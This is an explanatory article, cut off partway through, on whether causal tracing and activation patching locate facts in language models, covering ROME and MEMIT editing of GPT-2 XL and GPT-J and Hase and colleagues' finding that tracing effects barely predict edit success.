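# Challenges to Causal Localization Claims: Causal Tracing, Model Editing and Subspace Patching

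## What does it mean to locate a behaviour inside a language model?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains the behaviour of neural networks by studying their internal computations. Much of this work is localization, which means arguing that a particular part of a model is responsible for a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right city. Researchers usually support such a claim with an intervention, in which they alter the part and observe the effect on the output. In 2023 two groups argued that well-known interventions on language models supported weaker conclusions than many readers had drawn from them. One dispute was about where a model stores facts, and the other was about which directions within a layer's activity carry a given piece of information.

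### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in a text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a model that has learned the relevant fact will give "Paris" a high probability. We count each word in this prompt as one token, although a real model may well split "Eiffel" into pieces.

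The model first turns each token into a vector, which is just a list of numbers. In GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model that researchers like because it is easy to experiment on, the list has 768 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in this case. Every token position keeps its own vector all the way up, and a layer changes that vector only by adding to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

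The running total is called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) presents a way of analysing transformers based on it. If we ignore some rescaling steps, the stream at any layer equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Localization looks feasible in large part because researchers can examine the terms of this sum separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position, here the one for "in", into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

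Before the first layer, the vector at "in" contains nothing about a tower. Attention heads have to bring that information from earlier positions. Each head computes a query vector from the stream at "in", and a key vector and a value vector from the stream at every position up to and including "in". It compares the query with each key to get weights that sum to one. It uses those weights to average the value vectors, and another matrix maps the average back to 768 numbers. Each layer runs several heads in parallel and adds their outputs. If a head at "in" puts most of its weight on "Tower", whatever the value vector at "Tower" holds moves to "in". Information flows only forwards through the text, so "Eiffel" never receives anything from "Tower".

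The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. A first matrix, the up-projection, expands the 768 numbers to 3,072. A nonlinear function then acts on each of those, and a second matrix, the down-projection, reduces the result to 768 numbers, which the model adds to the stream. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), attention brings the features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, and an MLP layer combines them into a stronger signal for the Golden Gate Bridge. Something similar presumably has to happen with "Eiffel" and "Tower" before a model can produce "Paris".

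A "place" in a transformer is a component at a given layer and token position. For a five-token prompt, GPT-2 Small has 60 MLP outputs and 720 attention head outputs, any of which might affect the model's answer.

### Activation patching

One way to search these places is to collect activations from many prompts about landmarks and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict each landmark's city from the activations at one place. If the probe does well on landmarks outside its training set, the activations at that place contain information about the city. But this is only a correlation, and the rest of the model may not use that information.

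Activation patching is the standard next step. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe it with the same landmark:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in".
2. Store the activation of one component, for instance the output of one attention head.
3. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite that component's activation with the stored one, and let the later layers compute as usual.

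The second run gives "Rome" without the overwriting. If overwriting the component changes the answer to "Paris", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. The patched output tends to fall between the two, so researchers compare the logits of "Paris" and "Rome". They repeat this test for every component of interest.

Patching gives better evidence than a probe can because it holds so much fixed. The patched run has the same Colosseum prompt, the same weights, and the same value for every activation that does not depend on the patched one, so any difference in the output must have come through the patched activation. People who study economies or human brains can rarely control an experiment this closely.

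The result still depends on the choice of prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that patching detects only the components that process the *difference* between two prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" share a language, a grammar and a relation, so patching between them will not reveal the components that handle these. To find where the model represents the language, one would patch into the English Colosseum prompt from its Italian translation. To find what selects the attribute, one would keep the Colosseum in both prompts and change the attribute from its city to its country. Ablation, the older technique of setting an activation to zero, cannot separate these because it removes everything the activation carried.

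The direction of the patch determines what it tests. Copying activations from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the original activations were necessary to maintain it. If a model needs two components together to answer "Paris", restoring one does not recover the answer, but breaking either one destroys it. If either component is enough alone, restoring one recovers the answer and breaking one has no effect. Real models have some redundancy of this kind. When researchers disable certain attention heads, backup heads that are normally idle partly compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so the original heads looked much less important than they were.

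Technical choices can also affect the result. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the metric or the way of corrupting the prompt could change the interpretability result, at least in the models they tested, which had up to 6 billion parameters.

### Four claims

Suppose a researcher announces that the fact about the Eiffel Tower is located in the layer 6 MLP at the token "Tower". This could mean any of the following:

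1. The information is present there. Someone with access to the activation could work out the city from it.
2. The model uses it there. In an ordinary run, later computation draws on this information to produce "Paris".
3. Changing that place changes the behaviour. Overwriting the activation, or altering the weights, can turn "Paris" into "Rome".
4. That place is the best one to change. No other place would give a more successful edit.

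It is easy to slide from one of these to another, and each step can fail.

Information can be present in a language model but unused simply because of the architecture. After the last layer, the residual stream at "Tower" may still contain a clear signal for Paris. But the model predicts the next word from the stream at "in", and no attention layer remains to move information between the two positions. A probe at "Tower" would therefore detect the signal, but a patch there would not change the prediction.

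The cases are less obvious in trained models. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a Google model that predicts words from the context on both sides. A simple probe on BERT's activations could identify whether a word began a phrase with about 85 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers then removed every direction in the activations that let such a probe succeed, and BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. Removing fine-grained part-of-speech information in the same way cut accuracy from 94.1 to 12.3 per cent, whereas removing an equal number of random directions left it at 56.5 per cent. Both properties were readable at that point in the model, but only part of speech seemed to matter for the prediction. (When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, removing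 the phrase information lowered accuracy by just under one percentage point.) This does not prove that BERT ignores phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may use them at an earlier stage, and Barez and colleagues note that a model can keep a second copy of whatever the experimenter removes.

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, found that the layer where a probe could best read information from a model was not where injecting that information had the most effect. They had Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, hold conversations with partners whose level of expertise it had to infer from their writing. A probe could pick the right one of four levels with 79 per cent accuracy at layer 8, but did little better than chance by layer 40. They then injected the difference between an expert and a less expert partner at various layers and measured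 how much of it reached the last layer, on a scale where 1 means all of it. The effect was 0.01 at layer 8, where the probe did best, and 0.86 at layer 36. Some of that rise is built in, because the score is 1 by construction when the difference is injected at the layer where it is measured. The near-zero effect at layer 8 is the informative result, and it comes from one model and 28 synthetic conversations.

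Conversely, patching can identify activations that affect a model's output but that probing would miss. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations at an object's position flipped the model's count, even though probes recovered little about the count from those activations. But patching could not show what those activations contributed.

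Changing a place in a model can change a behaviour even if the model does not normally use that place to produce it. Suppose we add a large vector to the stream at "in", just before the last layer, chosen to raise the logit of "Rome". The model will now put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and probably the Taj Mahal too, but this does not show that the model stores its knowledge of landmarks just before the last layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. The region looked essential because the sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream.

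Claiming that a component is "the best place to change" a behaviour requires comparing it with other components, which many studies never do. Researchers have commonly checked a localization by editing the suggested component and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) lists three questions this check leaves open: whether edits succeed in proportion to the strength of the localization, whether that component was necessary for the change, and whether it was the best choice. Even if an edit at layer 6 succeeds, edits at layers 3 and 15 might work just as well, so researchers have to test those layers too.

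### Nullspace and rowspace

A little linear algebra shows how a layer can hold information that nothing later can use. Consider a tiny layer whose hidden activation has two numbers, (a, b), and whose down-projection just adds them, so that the output is a + b. If the activation is (5, 1), the output is 6. Now add 3 to the first number and subtract 3 from the second. The activation becomes (8, −2), and the output is still 6. Any movement along the direction (1, −1) cancels out in this way. The directions that a matrix maps to zero make up its nullspace, and the directions at right angles to them, here (1, 1), make up its rowspace. Every activation splits into one part of each kind:

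(5, 1) = (3, 3) + (2, −2)

The rowspace part (3, 3) produces the whole output of 6, and the nullspace part (2, −2) produces nothing.

Suppose the Eiffel Tower prompt gives the activation (5, 1) and the Colosseum prompt gives (1, 5). A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gets 4 for one and −4 for the other, so it can tell them apart without error. But the layer adds the two numbers, so its output is 6 for both prompts. Patching the activation from one run into the other leaves this output unchanged, because the two activations differ only along the layer's nullspace. A direction is causally disconnected if, like this one, changes along it cannot affect the model's output.

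In a real MLP layer, the down-projection has a large nullspace. In GPT-2 Small, it maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation, three quarters of the total, map to zero. The hidden activation affects the rest of the model only through this projection.

### The two challenges

Hase and colleagues challenged the assumption that finding where a model stores a fact shows where to edit it. The methods at issue, causal tracing and ROME, came from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Causal tracing is a form of patching that corrupts the subject of a prompt with noise and then restores clean activations. ROME rewrites a single fact by altering one MLP matrix. Makelov and colleagues challenged finer-grained claims, which rest on patching only some directions of an activation. Their main target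 was distributed alignment search, which learns those directions by gradient descent. Atticus Geiger and co-authors had introduced the method, and several of them replied in January 2024 in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They accepted much of the mathematics but rejected the word "illusion".

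## How does causal tracing work, and how did it lead to ROME?

Causal tracing is activation patching that uses a damaged copy of the prompt instead of a prompt about a second landmark. Meng and colleagues used it to look for where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They then built ROME to overwrite facts at the places they had found. They meant the editing to test the localization, because if they understood where and how the model stored a fact, they should be able to replace it.

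### The clean, corrupted and restored runs

A fact here is a triple of subject, relation and object, for instance (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object. One trace takes three runs:

1. Clean run: run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and store every activation.
2. Corrupted run: use the same prompt, but add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model loses much of its information about the subject and will probably get the answer wrong.
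3. Restored run: repeat the corrupted run, but put one clean activation back at a chosen layer and token, and let the later layers compute as usual.

The tracing effect is the difference between the last two runs:

tracing effect = P(Seattle | noised subject, activation restored) − P(Seattle | noised subject)

Hase and colleagues plotted a trace for this prompt. The subject takes up four tokens ("The", "Space", "Need", "le"). The model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so a restoration could recover at most 0.922. If restoring an activation raised the probability to 0.6, for example, its tracing effect would be 0.599, about 65 per cent of the probability lost to the noise.

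Meng and colleagues used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors, and averaged over ten draws for each prompt. The noise has to be this strong because, when they tried one standard deviation, the probability of the answer fell so little that they could hardly measure how much a restoration recovered.

Meng and colleagues restored three kinds of activation: the whole residual stream at one token and layer, the outputs of MLP layers, and the outputs of attention layers. Restoring a single residual stream vector could have a large effect, but restoring a single MLP output generally had a negligible one. They took this to mean that the information builds up over several layers, so for MLP and attention outputs they restored a window of ten adjacent layers at once. For example, the result plotted at layer 17 comes from restoring layers 13 to 22 together.

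### What the traces showed on average

Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The correct answer's probability averaged 27.0 per cent in the clean runs and 8.5 per cent in the corrupted runs, which left about 18.5 percentage points to recover.

Restoring the residual stream had a large effect in two regions. One was the late layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected, because the prediction is read from there. The other was the middle layers at the last token of the subject ("le" in our example), before the prompt mentions a city. Restoring the residual stream at this token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average. Restoring a window of ten MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, and a window of attention outputs only 1.6. Attention had its largest effect at the last token of the prompt, around layer 32, where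 restoring a window recovered about 8 points.

A further experiment tested whether the effect of restoring the subject's representation depends on the MLP layers there. Meng and colleagues restored a clean residual stream vector at the last subject token, but froze that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values so they could not respond to the restored vector. Restoring the lowest layers now had almost no effect, whereas restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing attention instead produced no such change. So a clean vector from a low layer helps only if the middle MLP layers can process it, and by the higher layers that processing has already happened.

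"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes a mechanism based on its causal tracing results. The middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject at its last token and add properties of the subject to the residual stream. Attention in later layers then copies the relevant property to the end of the prompt. The paper also conjectures that a model could store any fact equally well in any one of the middle MLP layers. Short accounts of the paper tend to omit this conjecture, but it matters for the later dispute because it already implies that an edit need not go exactly where the old fact was.

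The decisive token varied between individual facts. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token for recalling the manufacturer was "Windows". For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it was "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered. The averages show signs of similar variation. The best MLP window for each separate prompt restored the right answer's probability to 23.6 per cent on average, close to the clean 27.0, but the best single location for all prompts restored it to only 15.0. Picking the best of many noisy measurements would produce some of that gap anyway, but some of it presumably arises because the effect peaks in different places for different facts.

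The general pattern has held up fairly well in other models. Meng and colleagues found it in GPT-2 models with a few hundred million parameters and in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion, although the peak layers differed. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports the same two regions in every language model it covers, using a faster, gradient-based method related to patching. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds the early region at the last subject token even in models that fill in masked words instead of generating text from left to right. The role of the MLP layers varies more between models. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), recall is concentrated in early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and Meta's LLaMA models, but in early attention layers in Alibaba's Qwen models.

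### How much of the peak comes from the procedure?

Token vectors with this much noise did not occur in the model's training, so the noise may disrupt computations unrelated to the fact as well as hide the subject. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token replacement, such as the swap between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum in the previous section. Replacing tokens produces an ordinary sentence, so the activations stay within their usual range.

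They assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts from Meng and colleagues' data and restored five MLP layers at a time at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL. They saw a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it was hardly visible with replacement. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement.

Zhang and Nanda's evidence that noise disrupts the model comes from a different task, indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". At the end of the sentence, attention heads called name movers attend to the right name and copy it. On ordinary sentences, they gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, shifted the heads' attention to "John". Adding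 noise to the second "John" split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the earlier heads that direct the name movers then brought the logit difference in favor of "Mary" back to 1.04 after replacement, but only to 0.49 after noise.

This shows that noise can break a mechanism in a way that a restoration does not repair. It does not quite show that the peak for facts is an artefact, and Zhang and Nanda do not say it is. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they found the reverse, with replacement giving a peak up to four times sharper than noise. The gap for facts may also have a more benign explanation. The Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower are both landmarks in European capitals, so replacing one with the other leaves much of the information the model needs to name a city. Noise removes that information too, so the measured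 effect of a restoration includes bringing it back. On this reading, the two methods measure the recall of different amounts of information, and the larger peak is less specific to the fact but not wrong.

Meng and colleagues had also tried drawing the noise from two other distributions and, separately, corrupting an extra token after the subject. The pattern survived each time, with smaller effects. But all of these corruptions were still noise, so the results don't answer the objection. Noise doesn't always distort the findings, however. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that noise made a model produce degenerate text, such as repeated characters and fragments of code, in 6 of 10 test cases, but that every structural finding held when neutral words replaced the noise. Researchers still use noise at three standard deviations, for example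 in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026).

The choice of metric affects the claim about the last subject token. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers at that token and divided by the total at the middle subject tokens. With noise, the ratio was 1.74 when they measured the probability of the right answer, as Meng and colleagues did, and 0.77 when they measured the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. By the second measure, the middle tokens mattered more than the last one. With replacement, the last token mattered more on both measures, but the ratio fell from 4.33 to 1.22.

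The results of causal tracing also depend on restoring a window of several layers at once. If ten layers contribute independently, restoring them together should have about the same effect as the sum of restoring each alone. Zhang and Nanda made this comparison using the original settings, noise and probability. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint restoration peaked at 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak, around layer 15. They suggest that a wide window may inflate the effect by keeping corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers, or that the layers may perform a computation together that none of them can do alone, in which case the larger effect is real. The data do not show which explanation is correct. Under either one, the effect comes from restoring the whole window, which spans a fifth of the model,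 so it cannot be attributed to a single layer.

Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting prompts by replacing tokens where possible, measuring effects with the logit difference, and patching single layers before trying windows of layers. Their results on GPT-2 XL leave the case for a broad band of middle MLP layers reasonably strong, but weaken the case for a sharp peak within that band.

### An MLP layer as a memory

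ROME assumes that an MLP layer stores facts in its down-projection matrix, W, which acts as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. W turns the layer's hidden vector, taken after the nonlinearity, into an output. Meng and colleagues call the hidden vector a key (unrelated to the keys in attention) and the output a value. If the key represents the Space Needle, the value should contain the model's information about the Space Needle.

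Suppose the layer has stored many pairs, with the keys as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V. No single matrix can match thousands of pairs exactly, so assume that training found the W with the smallest total squared error, ‖WK − V‖². To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key k for the Space Needle and a value v that makes the model say "Paris". It then looks for a new matrix W′ that fits the old pairs as well as possible while matching the new one exactly:

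minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k = v

To compute the key, Meng and colleagues run the model on the subject's name with various short random texts in front of it. They record the hidden vector at the last subject token, after the nonlinearity, and average these vectors across the runs. The prefixes make the key less dependent on one context, and leaving them out lowered ROME's overall editing score from 89.2 to 86.1.

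The value is an MLP output that encodes "located in Paris". It isn't known in advance, so ROME searches for it by gradient descent. With the model's weights fixed, ROME adjusts the layer's output vector at the last subject token until the model answers "Paris", again with random prefixes. A second term in the objective penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower.

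**The update.** The original W minimises the error on the old pairs, so it satisfies WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a vector Λ whose value the constraint will determine, gives W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, and therefore

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Requiring W′k = v then fixes the multiplier:

Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

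The added matrix is a column vector times a row vector, which is what "rank one" means. It can push the layer's output along only one direction, Λ, a property that later connected ROME to the dispute about subspaces. For any other key q, the output changes by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

so the new fact leaks into other subjects to the extent that their keys overlap with k.

For example, the toy layer from the previous section adds its two inputs, so its W is the row (1, 1), and the Eiffel Tower's key (5, 1) gives 6. If we want that key to give 10 and take C to be the identity matrix, then kᵀk = 26, Λ = 4/26 ≈ 0.154, and the new matrix is about (1.77, 1.15). The key (5, 1) now gives 10. The Colosseum's key (1, 5), which also gave 6, now gives 7.54 because it overlaps somewhat with the Eiffel Tower's key. A key at right angles to the Eiffel Tower's, such as (1, −5), gives −4 both before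 and after the edit.

The matrix C limits the leakage by steering the update away from directions in which other keys tend to be large. If the stored keys typically had larger second entries, so that C had 1 and 4 on its diagonal, the Colosseum's output would rise by 0.99 instead of 1.54. The keys stored in a real model are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 hidden vectors collected by running the model on Wikipedia. Treating W as the best fit to a set of stored pairs is also a simplifying assumption, because the model wasn't explicitly trained to fit such pairs. The formula guarantees that the layer will output v for k, but experiments are needed to check whether the edit leaves everything else unchanged.

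### CounterFact and the main results

Existing tests were too easy for this purpose. On zsRE, an older question-answering benchmark, ROME made the edited answer the model's top prediction 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 99.6 per cent for plain fine-tuning. zsRE tested for side effects on randomly chosen facts, which an edit to a fact about the Space Needle, for example, is unlikely to affect.

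Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records, each with a false fact to edit into the model. False facts are a harder test because the model initially assigns them low probability. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two paraphrases of the prompt and ten prompts about neighbours, which are other subjects that share the true answer, such as the Turkish Red Crescent. It also has prompts for longer text, such as a sentence about the restaurants around the headquarters. An edit succeeds if the new object becomes more probable than the true one. This should also hold for the paraphrases, but for the neighbours the true object should remain more probable.

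The percentages below are success rates on 7,500 of these records, edited one at a time in GPT-2 XL. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three, so a method that does very badly on any of them gets a low overall score.

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
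| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND (a trained network proposes the edit) | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Almost any editing method can make a model give a new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Only ROME also made the model give that answer to paraphrases without changing its answers about similar subjects, and it scored 91.5 overall on GPT-J. After an edit that changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model wrote that the tower was across from St Peter's Basilica.

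ROME's edits had limitations. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from edited models and found ROME's more consistent with the new fact than those from constrained fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent. The edits also work in only one direction. Changing what the model writes after "The Space Needle is" does not change what it writes after "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so if the model stores this fact at all, it stores it separately for each direction.

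### From one fact to thousands

ROME edits one fact at a time, and its performance deteriorates when researchers apply it repeatedly to the same model. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a successor, MEMIT, with two main changes.

The first replaces the exact constraint with a compromise, in which MEMIT minimises the squared error on the old pairs plus the squared error on all the new ones. This lets it insert thousands of facts in one calculation. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the major difference between the two objectives. The difference hardly matters for a single fact in a single layer, where MEMIT's update equals ROME's multiplied by s/(1 + s). Here s = kᵀC⁻¹k, and C includes a weight for how strongly to protect old facts. In the toy layer with the identity matrix, s is 26 and the edited output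 would be 9.85 instead of 10.

The second change spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, the freezing experiment suggested that MLP layers 3 to 8 jointly mediate recall, so MEMIT edits all six. It first finds a residual stream vector at layer 8 that produces the new answer, then edits the layers in ascending order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest.

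After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 85.8 overall, while ROME, which made the edits one at a time, scored 50.3. ROME performed well up to 10 edits but was declining by 32. Much of MEMIT's advantage comes from inserting the facts as a batch. When *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to one fact at a time, its neighbour score also fell continuously, although it lost just over a third as many earlier edits as ROME did.

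### Which layers were best to edit, on average?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where ROME edits. In GPT-2 XL they chose layer 18 because it was near the centre of the MLP effects and because the freezing experiment showed the MLP outputs starting to matter less around that layer. In GPT-J they used layer 5, counting from zero. Hase and colleagues call it layer 6 because they count from one.

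Meng and colleagues also checked this choice by running ROME at many combinations of layer and token in GPT-2 XL and averaging the results over facts. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where paraphrase and neighbour scores peaked in the middle layers and the paraphrase score was highest at layer 18. They describe these results as strongly correlated with the tracing results, and as evidence that they had understood where the model stores facts. Similarly, their MEMIT experiments on GPT-J found that editing a set of late MLP layers with small tracing effects worked considerably worse than editing layers within the traced range.

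"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also tested fine-tuning the attention weights at layer 33 of GPT-2 XL, where attention had its largest tracing effects. The edited model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome when given the prompt used for the edit. When asked what the Eiffel Tower was, it still described a symbol of France. This fits the idea that late attention only reads out what earlier MLP layers have recalled. But the comparison with ROME changed the editing method as well as the location, so it cannot show how much of the difference in results was due to location.

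The fine-tuning baselines point to the same problem. Meng and colleagues chose which layer to fine-tune by trial and error on 50 records, settling on layer 1 for plain fine-tuning in GPT-2 XL and layer 21 in GPT-J. Both are well outside the range that tracing had identified. The best layer to edit seems to depend on the editing method, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the best layer reveals where the fact is.

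Averaging over facts also hides whether each fact is easiest to edit at the layer where its tracing effect is largest. Suppose ROME works best in the middle layers for every fact, for reasons unrelated to where each fact is stored. The average editing curve would then peak in the middle layers, and so would the average tracing curve if most facts have their largest tracing effects there. The two curves would match even if a fact with its largest tracing effect at layer 30 were no easier to edit at that layer than any other fact. Ruling this out requires comparing tracing and editing separately for each fact, and when Hase and colleagues did so, the relationship disappeared.

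## Does causal tracing predict where an edit will succeed?

Hase and colleagues came to test causal tracing after trying to improve ROME. In AXRP's *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), a podcast interview, Hase recalled that the published results replicated well, but that about 20 per cent of facts seemed to sit in later layers. Editing those facts in later layers, and the rest in early layers, looked like an easy improvement, but early layers turned out to be better places to edit even the exceptions. The group, from Google Research and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, then compared tracing with editing one fact at a time, and presented the work as a spotlight paper at NeurIPS 2023.

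The exceptions were common in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. ROME edits layer 6 by default (counting from one, here and below), and MEMIT edits layers 4 to 9. Many facts had their largest tracing effect outside that range, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

### How a relation between averages can vanish

Suppose we trace and edit four facts at two layers, and get these invented results:

| Fact | Tracing effect, layer 6 | Tracing effect, layer 20 | Edit score, layer 6 | Edit score, layer 20 |
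|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

C and D have larger tracing effects at layer 20 than at layer 6, but editing them at layer 20 instead would lower each edit score by 0.3. The bottom row doesn't show this mismatch, because layer 6 has higher values than layer 20 there on both measures. Tracing doesn't predict edit scores within a layer either, since A and C have very different tracing effects at layer 6 but the same edit score.

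Hase and colleagues measured this with R², the share of the variation in edit scores that a regression accounts for. In our table, a regression on the layer alone predicts a score of 0.85 for every edit at layer 6 and 0.55 for every edit at layer 20, and its R² is 0.90. A regression on the tracing effect alone has an R² of 0.18, but only because tracing effects happen to be larger at the layer where edits work better. We therefore judge tracing by how much it raises the R² of a regression that already includes the layer. Here, adding the tracing effect leaves the R² at 0.90.

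### The experiment on GPT-J

Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of CounterFact and kept only the facts that GPT-J already knew, since knowledge the model lacks can't be located. They counted a fact as known if the right answer appeared in the first 36 tokens GPT-J generated after the prompt. GPT-J passed this test on 32.6 per cent of the prompts, and the final sample had 652 facts. They used ROME to edit each fact at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, starting from the unedited model each time, for a total of 5,868 combinations of fact and layer.

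For each fact and layer, they needed one number for tracing and one for editing. For tracing, they restored five adjacent MLP outputs at a time and took the largest effect at any token. They then divided by the probability that the noise had removed:

fractional tracing effect = (P(true answer) when restored − P(true answer) when noised) / (P(true answer) when clean − P(true answer) when noised)

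A value of 0 means the restoration had no effect, and 1 means it recovered all of the original probability. The Space Needle example in the previous section would score 0.65.

For editing, their main measure was the rewrite score:

rewrite score = (P(new answer) after the edit − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

One CounterFact edit changes the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden. If the edit raised the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.804, the rewrite score would be 0.784/0.98 = 0.8. This score is a finer measure than the yes-or-no success rate that Meng and colleagues reported.

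Hase and colleagues also computed a paraphrase score, which applies the same formula to reworded prompts, and a neighbourhood score, which is 1 if the edit leaves predictions for similar subjects unchanged and 0 if it changes them as much as possible. The overall score is the plain average of the three.

At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. It should have been clearly positive if edits worked best where tracing located the fact. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The negative sign probably means little, because the correlation accounts for under 2 per cent of the variation and shrank to −0.006 when Hase and colleagues used the original unscaled measures and looked only at the last subject token.

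The regressions on all the layers together gave these values:

| Predictors of ROME's rewrite score | R² |
|---|---|
| Edit layer alone | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect alone | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

The combined regression fits a separate line for each layer, so it would detect a relationship that held at only some layers. It still explained only 0.1 percentage points more of the variation than a regression on the layer alone. That improvement is statistically significant, but with thousands of edits even a negligible effect can be significant.

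### Five editing problems and four methods

One possible explanation is that inserting a false fact is the wrong task to compare with tracing. The location of the old fact might not matter for writing a new one, but it should surely matter for erasing the old one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried five editing problems, which we can illustrate with the university in Madrid:

1. Error injection is the standard problem, in which the edit should make "Sweden" more probable.
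2. In tracing reversal, the target is whatever answer the model gave when noise corrupted the subject. The edit should take the model from the right answer back to that one.
3. Fact erasure makes "Spain" less probable. Hase and colleagues used the 489 facts whose true answer had a probability of at least 0.02, so that there was something to erase.
4. Fact amplification makes "Spain" even more probable than it already is.
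5. Fact forcing adds noise to the subject, as causal tracing does, and edits the weights until the model answers "Spain" anyway.

Hase and colleagues acknowledge that nobody needs fact forcing in practice. They included it because it is the editing task most similar to causal tracing. Both start from a noised subject and try to recover the correct answer, but fact forcing changes weights while causal tracing restores activations.

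The study tested four editing methods on each problem: ROME, MEMIT applied to five layers, fine-tuning of one MLP layer, and fine-tuning of five adjacent MLP layers. Both fine-tuning methods limited how much any weight could change. The five-layer methods make the comparison fairer to tracing because they can edit exactly the five layers that a trace restores.

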